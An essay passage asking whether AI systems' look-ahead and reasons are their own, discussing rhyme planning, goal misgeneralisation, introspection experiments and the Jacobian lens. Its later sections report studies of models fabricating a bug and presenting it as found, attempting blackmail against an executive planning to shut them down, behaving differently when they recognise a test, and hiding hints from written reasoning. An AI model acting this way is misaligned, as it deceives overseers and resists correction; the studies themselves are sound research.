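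A language model is like the network with the record, but much larger. Its prompt, the text it receives, can include a new rule or a list of earlier attempts and their results. The model's output depends on this text, so its behaviour can change during a conversation even though its weights do not. Researchers call this in-context learning.

It lets researchers test a model's look-ahead. Suppose someone asks a model for a rhyming couplet and says that a program will delete the last word of each line. A rhyme in the last word would be useless, so a model that adjusts fully will put the rhyme one word earlier, where it will end the line after the deletion. Researchers could look for the rhyme word in the model's activity at the line break, and intervene on that activity to see whether the model is now building the line towards the earlier position. If the model still builds towards a rhyme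 in the last position, its look-ahead has outlasted its use, like the early shutdown in the bacteria. If it moves the rhyme, it has adjusted within seconds and without training.

The chess network that learned from Stockfish has no such channel, because it receives only a position and a possible move. If two players agree that whoever gets checkmated wins, they can't give the network the new rule, and its output will still favor moves that now lose. Its developers would have to retrain it or change the program around it.

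The Sokoban agent is somewhere in between. It sees the board after every push and can replace a blocked route with another. Researchers tested it on larger boards, but with the same rules. If each push moved a box two squares, the weights that extend a route would still represent the box as moving one. The agent could presumably make a new plan from wherever the box landed, and then misjudge the next push in the same way. The rules never changed during training, so the agent probably can't learn the new one unless it is trained further.

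Tests with new boards or chess positions can't reveal this difference, because they change the situation but not the effects of each action. A system with a fixed but general method can therefore do well on them. To find out what updates the method itself, researchers have to change the rules or the rewards.

### Goals that persist after they stop fitting

A system can change how it pursues a goal without changing the goal itself. The agent that trained on red doors might find its way round a new wall, but go to a red vase instead of the blue door. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system's abilities carry over to new conditions but the goal it acquired is not the one its developers intended.

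Whether the agent's look-ahead has stopped being useful depends on the standard we use. The trip to the vase is a waste by the standard of the training reward, but if the agent is pursuing red things, the trip is a success and there is nothing to correct. We can find out what it is pursuing by moving the vase and the door separately. If the route follows the vase and ignores the door, the agent is steering towards red things. Kenton and colleagues recommend this kind of test for deciding what a system is trying to influence.

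Training did not reward such a goal for its own sake, so its persistence can count as evidence that the network's plans are its own. By contrast, when the bacteria shut down their oxygen machinery at the wrong time, they were making their usual response to the usual cue rather than pursuing another goal, and the response happened to be harmful.

Not every rigid habit is a goal, though. An agent that turns left at every red object might reach the vase by luck. To meet Bennett's unity condition, it would have to take many different routes that have only the red things in common. Even then, other learned tendencies may stop it from acting on what it foresees, as caution did when Leela's network rejected winning sacrifices.

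### Flexibility that training produced

Someone who attributes a network's foresight to its training can object that in-context learning proves little, because training produced that too. The cheese example shows how training can produce it. If the cheese is usually on the right throughout training, always going right succeeds 70% of the time and following the record 66%, so training favours the rigid rule. If the cheese is usually on the right in half of the training runs and on the left in the other half, always going right succeeds only 50% of the time on average, while following the record still succeeds 66% of the time, so training favours following the record.

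Training on varied conditions thus favours a network that adjusts to them. Text is extremely varied, and a model predicts it better if it picks up the rules of the document it is reading. The model's flexibility therefore has its own free-floating rationale.

All this is true, but as with Dennett's robot, the same reasoning would count against people, whose ability to learn from experience evolved. It would also count against jays, since each jay inherited the ability to learn where its worms have gone.

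Lorenz distinguished natural selection from individual learning but, as Browne explains, knew that the two work together in a single piece of behaviour. In imprinting, a young animal inherits a readiness to attend to certain things during a sensitive period, but it has to get the details from what it perceives. Those details count as learned even though the readiness is inherited. Similarly, training may give a model the ability to use a record of results, but the contents of this record come from the conversation.

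The objection is stronger if training covered the change that we test. Texts in which somebody asks a poet not to rhyme are common, so a model that obeys such a request may have learned the response as a whole. Similarly, a bacterium with two inherited programs and a switch between them could change its behaviour within its lifetime, but both programs would have come from natural selection. A fair test needs a change that training is unlikely to have covered, just as Raby's experiment needed rooms that meant nothing to the jays' ancestors.

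An adjustment also lasts longer in a jay than in a language model. When a jay learns which tray keeps its worms, its brain changes, and the bird can use what it learned days later. A language model's adjustment depends on the text of the conversation. If the next conversation starts without that text, the model begins again from the same weights and makes the same mistake, unless its developers save the record or train it further. The model can correct its own look-ahead within a conversation, but over months its developers do most of the correcting.

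A system that can't adjust may still have foresight. Suppose a chess player hasn't heard that the rules have changed and delivering checkmate now loses the game. The player looks ahead, plans a mate in three and loses by carrying it out. The plan was still the player's own, even though it was a mistake. A frozen network that represents future moves and acts on them is in much the same position. But the player would change plans on hearing about the new rule, while the network has no input through which it could find out.

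## Must a system grasp why it looks ahead for the foresight to be its own?

A chess player who plans a mate in three can usually also explain that thinking ahead helps players avoid traps. Researchers have found later moves represented inside Leela's network, but nothing like this explanation. If a system must understand why planning is useful before the planning counts as its own, the network's look-ahead does not qualify, however accurate it is.

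### The coming word and the reason for choosing it early

In a line about a starving rabbit, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "like" because the line was going to end in "rabbit". It was going to end in "rabbit" because that rhymes with "grab it". Claude settled on a rhyme before starting the line because a writer who leaves the rhyme until last often finds that no rhyming word fits the sentence.

The experiments on this couplet support the first two reasons, but they give no evidence that Claude represents the third, the drawback of choosing late. If it doesn't, the rationale for looking ahead is free-floating, even though Claude represents the coming word.

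An invented example shows what representing the rationale might involve. Suppose that a good rhyme is worth 1 point, and that preparing one costs 0.1 points because it takes capacity away from other work. Then

gain from preparing = (chance of a good rhyme with preparation − chance without it) − 0.1

"Bell" has many rhymes, so preparing raises the chance of rhyming only from 85% to 90%, a net gain of −0.05. After "grab it", preparing raises the chance from 20% to 70%, a net gain of 0.4. A network with a fixed habit prepares in both cases, but one that estimates the gain and prepares only when it is positive represents something close to the rationale. Selective preparation alone wouldn't prove that a network does this, since training could have linked hard-to-rhyme endings directly to preparation. Researchers would have to find the estimate, lower it below zero and see whether the network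 stopped preparing.

### What it takes to own a reason

On a demanding view, a reason is yours only if you can reflect on it and state it. This fits how our own reasons seem to us. Someone who adds two numbers seems to know directly that they mean "plus" and not some other operation. The philosopher Ruth Millikan calls the belief in such privileged access to one's own meanings "meaning rationalism", and she argues against it. If the demanding view is right, a network that can't say why it plans has no reason of its own for planning, just as the cuckoo chick has no reason of its own for what it does.

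Dennett saw a vast difference between the chick and a cold-blooded murderer who "knows just what he is doing, and why", but he placed them at the ends of a spectrum. He criticised Dretske for wanting an all-or-nothing division between free-floating rationales and fully appreciated ones. He also thought learning couldn't supply that division, because it does not show an animal what its internal states mean. A rat that has learned to press a lever has gained a useful connection, but it may understand that connection no better than the chick understands its own.

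Dennett also wrote that representing our reasons is what gives us foresight. This seems to favour the demanding view, but he didn't say how many of our reasons we have to represent. If the reason for writing "like" is that the line will end in "rabbit", then Claude represents a reason for its action before it acts. It may not represent why having such reasons in advance is useful.

Someone could therefore hold that representing the goal is enough, provided that the representation guides the behaviour. The main argument for this is that the demand for further reasons has no natural end. If a network represented that rhymes chosen late often fail, we could ask whether it also represents why a failed rhyme matters, and then why that matters. People soon run out of answers to such questions too. A defender of the demanding view can reply that only the reason for planning counts, but then has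 to explain why that reason matters more than the others. Perhaps it matters because a planner that knows why planning helps can notice when it no longer does, though a system can still plan without this advantage.

In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) distinguishes deep and shallow theories of belief. Deep theories treat a belief as an internal state that a system can activate when it reasons, while shallow theories treat it as a disposition to respond suitably in a wide range of situations. On a shallow theory, a network could believe that rhymes chosen late tend to fail even if no internal state represented this. It would only need to prepare more carefully for awkward endings, stop preparing when nobody wanted a rhyme, and so on. The belief might not be explicit anywhere until an interpreter put it into words.

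Frankish repeats Dennett's warning against attributing more to a system than its behaviour supports. A thermostat doesn't believe that the room is too hot, because it can't distinguish rooms from anything else. If a network prepares every rhyme the same way, we have just as little reason to say it has a belief about late rhymes. So on a shallow theory, a rationale can become the system's own by degrees, as its behaviour depends on more of the circumstances that make the rationale true. This gradual standard fits Dennett's spectrum better than a test of whether the system can state its reason.

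### People who can't say why they plan

English speakers say "an" before "accountant", so they must have some information about the noun before they say the article. Small children do this without being able to explain it. Adults may mention the rule about vowels, but hardly any could say why it helps to have the noun ready so early, or when they began to do it. We still count the sentence as the speaker's own plan.

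People can also be wrong about their reasons. In the 1970s, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why, they talked about quality, and nobody mentioned position. The study shows that someone can give a fluent and sincere explanation that leaves out what made the difference. But the shoppers were choosing between things in plain view, so the result is weak evidence of how often people misunderstand their long-term plans.

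Frankish argues that people have two kinds of belief. We share the "basic" kind with other animals, and he identifies it with the dispositions that shallow theories describe. The "super" kind involves a commitment that we make in language. This distinction helps show what is right about the demanding view. One poet might always settle the rhyme first out of habit, while another has decided to do so because late rhymes fail. The second owns the policy in a way that the first does not, but both foresee the rhyme.

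A network's poor explanation of its planning is weak evidence that it lacks foresight. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) describe the "performance–existence fallacy" of inferring from a system's mistakes that it has no mind at all. They point out that children give irrelevant answers and make things up, and that adults remember events that never happened, yet nobody concludes that they have no thoughts. Likewise, a network may have planned even if it explains its planning badly. This argument only removes an objection, so evidence that the network does have foresight must come from elsewhere.

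### What models can report about themselves

The researchers who studied Claude's rhymes also traced how it adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum, and another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together, they produced 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method schools teach, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. Nothing in training required this explanation to match Claude's own method. It had presumably learned the explanation from human texts, whereas the method had developed because it gave correct sums.

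*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes two more favourable studies. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models could describe behaviour they had picked up from examples, although nobody had trained them to describe it. For instance, a model trained on insecure code could state that the code it writes is insecure. Binder and colleagues (2025) found that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, even when the others had been trained on records of that behaviour.

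In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) investigated how little it takes for a model to be able to describe its own learned behaviours. They left the model's original weights unchanged and found that training a single small addition, of the simplest mathematical form available, was enough. Adding one fixed pattern to the model's internal activity had nearly the same effect. Different tasks had independent patterns, so a model that can describe one of its learned behaviours doesn't necessarily have a general view of how it works.

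These studies also concern what a model does, not why. People can know that they tend to interrupt others without knowing why they do it. A model that correctly reported choosing its rhymes early would have this limited kind of self-knowledge, but the rationale for choosing early could still be free-floating.

### Testing whether a report depends on what it describes

A model's description of its own state may be correct by luck, or because the model has read about systems like itself. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore set four conditions for a report to count as introspective:

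- The report is accurate.
- It depends on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report.
- This dependence runs through the model's internal activity. A model that works out its state by reading what it has already written doesn't qualify.
- The model registers internally that it is in the state. An urge to say "love" can produce the sentence "I am thinking about love" without any such recognition.

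Lindsey tested this by putting known states into Claude models. For each of 50 words, he recorded the activity a model produced when asked about that word and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, sometimes injected one of the resulting patterns, and asked whether the model noticed anything.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the word in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injections also didn't make it more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so they weren't just biasing it toward "yes". These results are good evidence that some of its reports depend on its internal state, but also that it usually misses an injection. Lindsey acknowledges that he had only indirect evidence that his last condition was met.

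In another experiment, more relevant to foresight, Lindsey forced the model to answer with an unsuitable word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. It normally replied that the word was an accident. But if he injected the pattern for "bread" into its activity from before the forced answer, it more often accepted the word as intended. Injecting the pattern after the answer had no such effect. So the model seems to use a trace of what it had been about to say when it judges whether a word was its own.

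After accepting the word, the model also made up an explanation of why "bread" had come to mind, when the real cause was the injection. It could therefore consult the represented word while being wrong about the reason for it, which shows that access to an intention doesn't guarantee access to the reason behind it. However, the model had no way of knowing that an experimenter had interfered, and a person in the same position might do no better.

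### Plans that a model can put into words

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported a method for finding out which parts of a model's internal activity it is in a position to talk about. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. At each layer, they measured how a slight change in the activity at one position affects the model's final layer, both there and at later positions. They then averaged the results over 1,000 texts:

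J = average of (change in the final layer, now or later ÷ change in the present activity)

J, combined with the step that normally turns the final layer into words, lists the words that the current activity disposes the model to say. The averaging picks out what the activity would lead the model to say in many contexts, not just the current one.

The researchers used the lens on a couplet by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first line was "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When they swapped "fight" for "light" internally, the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The planned word is therefore in a form that the model can report, and the same form guides the words leading up to it.

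To test whether this form matters for reports, they asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. They split the model's representation of each item into the part that the lens captures, typically only 6–7% of the variation, and the rest. Replacing the first part with that of a different item put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the rest, with a change of the same size, did so in only 5%. Most of the model's representation of a sport therefore has very little effect on which sport it names.

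The way models break lines is a difficulty for the demanding view. A model that continues a text with lines of a fixed width has to track each line's length to break it in the right place. Gurnee and colleagues studied 11 passages and found practically no numbers in the lens while the model did this. Changing any counts in the forties to counts in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. But when they asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and in one passage the same change shifted the answer from 46 to 65.

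The model uses information about line length whether or not that information is in a form it can report, and a question can bring it into that form. If access made the preparation for a line break the model's own, the preparation would become its own when somebody asked about it, even though the mechanism that breaks the lines had not changed. A defender of the access requirement could say that the information only needs to be available on request. Line length meets this weaker condition, but nobody has shown that the rationale for planning rhymes early does.

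The lens is also poorly suited to finding a rationale, because it shows single words but not how they are connected. If it listed "late", "rhyme" and "fail", we still couldn't tell whether the model represented that late rhymes fail. Failing to find a rationale with the lens is therefore only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent one.

Gurnee and colleagues compare these reportable contents to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information conscious in the brain, but they take no position on whether the model has experiences. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss consciousness in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* Whether a plan belongs to the system that makes it seems to be a separate question, since people prepare many of their movements and words unconsciously.

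### Why written reasoning is imperfect evidence

We might look for a reasoning model's reasons in the steps it writes out, and those steps do contribute to the result. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the most active contents that the lens picks out, the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems held up much better if it wrote out its steps than if it had to answer at once. They concluded that the text stored intermediate results that the model would otherwise have had to carry internally.

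But a model's written reasoning can leave out what determined its answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, and identified the cases in which the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of these cases. In the rest, it wrote as though it had reached the answer from the question alone.

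A written explanation can also lag behind the model's internal processing. In one evaluation, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a program and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. According to Gurnee and colleagues, "fake" appeared in the lens as the model wrote that it would add something, before its text contained any word suggesting deception.

A model sometimes writes in its reasoning about something that did affect its behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in an invented scenario where it could blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down. It wrote that the situation was a test in 71% of runs and attempted blackmail in none of 180. When the researchers suppressed its internal representations of words such as "fake" and "scenario", it called the situation a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. So recognising the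 test had affected its behaviour. But it still refused in most of the altered runs, often on the ground that blackmail is wrong. A reader could not have learned from the original text how much each consideration mattered.

When planning a rhyme, a model may write that it will use "rabbit" and then compose the line. The written word can then guide the line as any other text in the model's context can, so the sentence is part of the plan as well as a report of it. But if the model adds that choosing the rhyme first gives better lines, that reason may not have influenced its decision to plan.

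### A reason at work or a learned description

Suppose a model correctly answers that it chooses rhymes early because late ones often don't fit. People who write about verse give this advice, so the model could repeat it even if it never planned a rhyme. Lindsey notes that human texts provide models with "a playbook for acting like introspective agents". The small Gemma model that improvised its rhyme might well give the same answer as Claude. Researchers could suppress the planning and check whether the model still claims to plan, to find out whether the answer depends on the planning.

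A reason learned from human text could still be the model's own. Suppose a student reads in a handbook that poets should settle the rhyme first. The advice becomes the student's reason once the student plans rhymes because of it. Likewise, whether the advice is a model's own reason depends mainly on whether the model's representation of it affects what the model does.

Gurnee and colleagues found that training a model to state certain principles can have such an effect. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write an ethical reflection when interrupted mid-task and asked for one. They then tested it without interruptions, having it write a progress report for each of 27 task records in which an agent looking for software bugs had made one up. The training lowered the model's average score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 for admitting the invention to 1 for presenting it as real.

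Words such as "honestly" and "truth" had become more active in the lens, although the model wrote no reflection. When the researchers suppressed such words inside the model, the score rose again to 0.22. The same suppression left the untrained version at 0.25. In a second test, the model played professionals with secret instructions to deceive. Training reduced its deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and suppression raised it to 0.23. The suppressed words therefore account for much but not all of the improvement.

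These experiments were about honesty, and an active representation of "truth" is much less than a reason one could argue with. But the same method might work for look-ahead. Researchers could train a model to explain, when asked, why it helps to choose a rhyme early. They could then give it poems where the explanation doesn't apply, for example because the user has already supplied the last word of every line, and see whether it stops searching for its own rhymes. If it did, and if suppressing its representation of the explanation made it start searching again, the rationale would no longer be free-floating in that model. It would be one of the model's own reasons for planning or not planning, even though the model planned rhymes before it had that reason.
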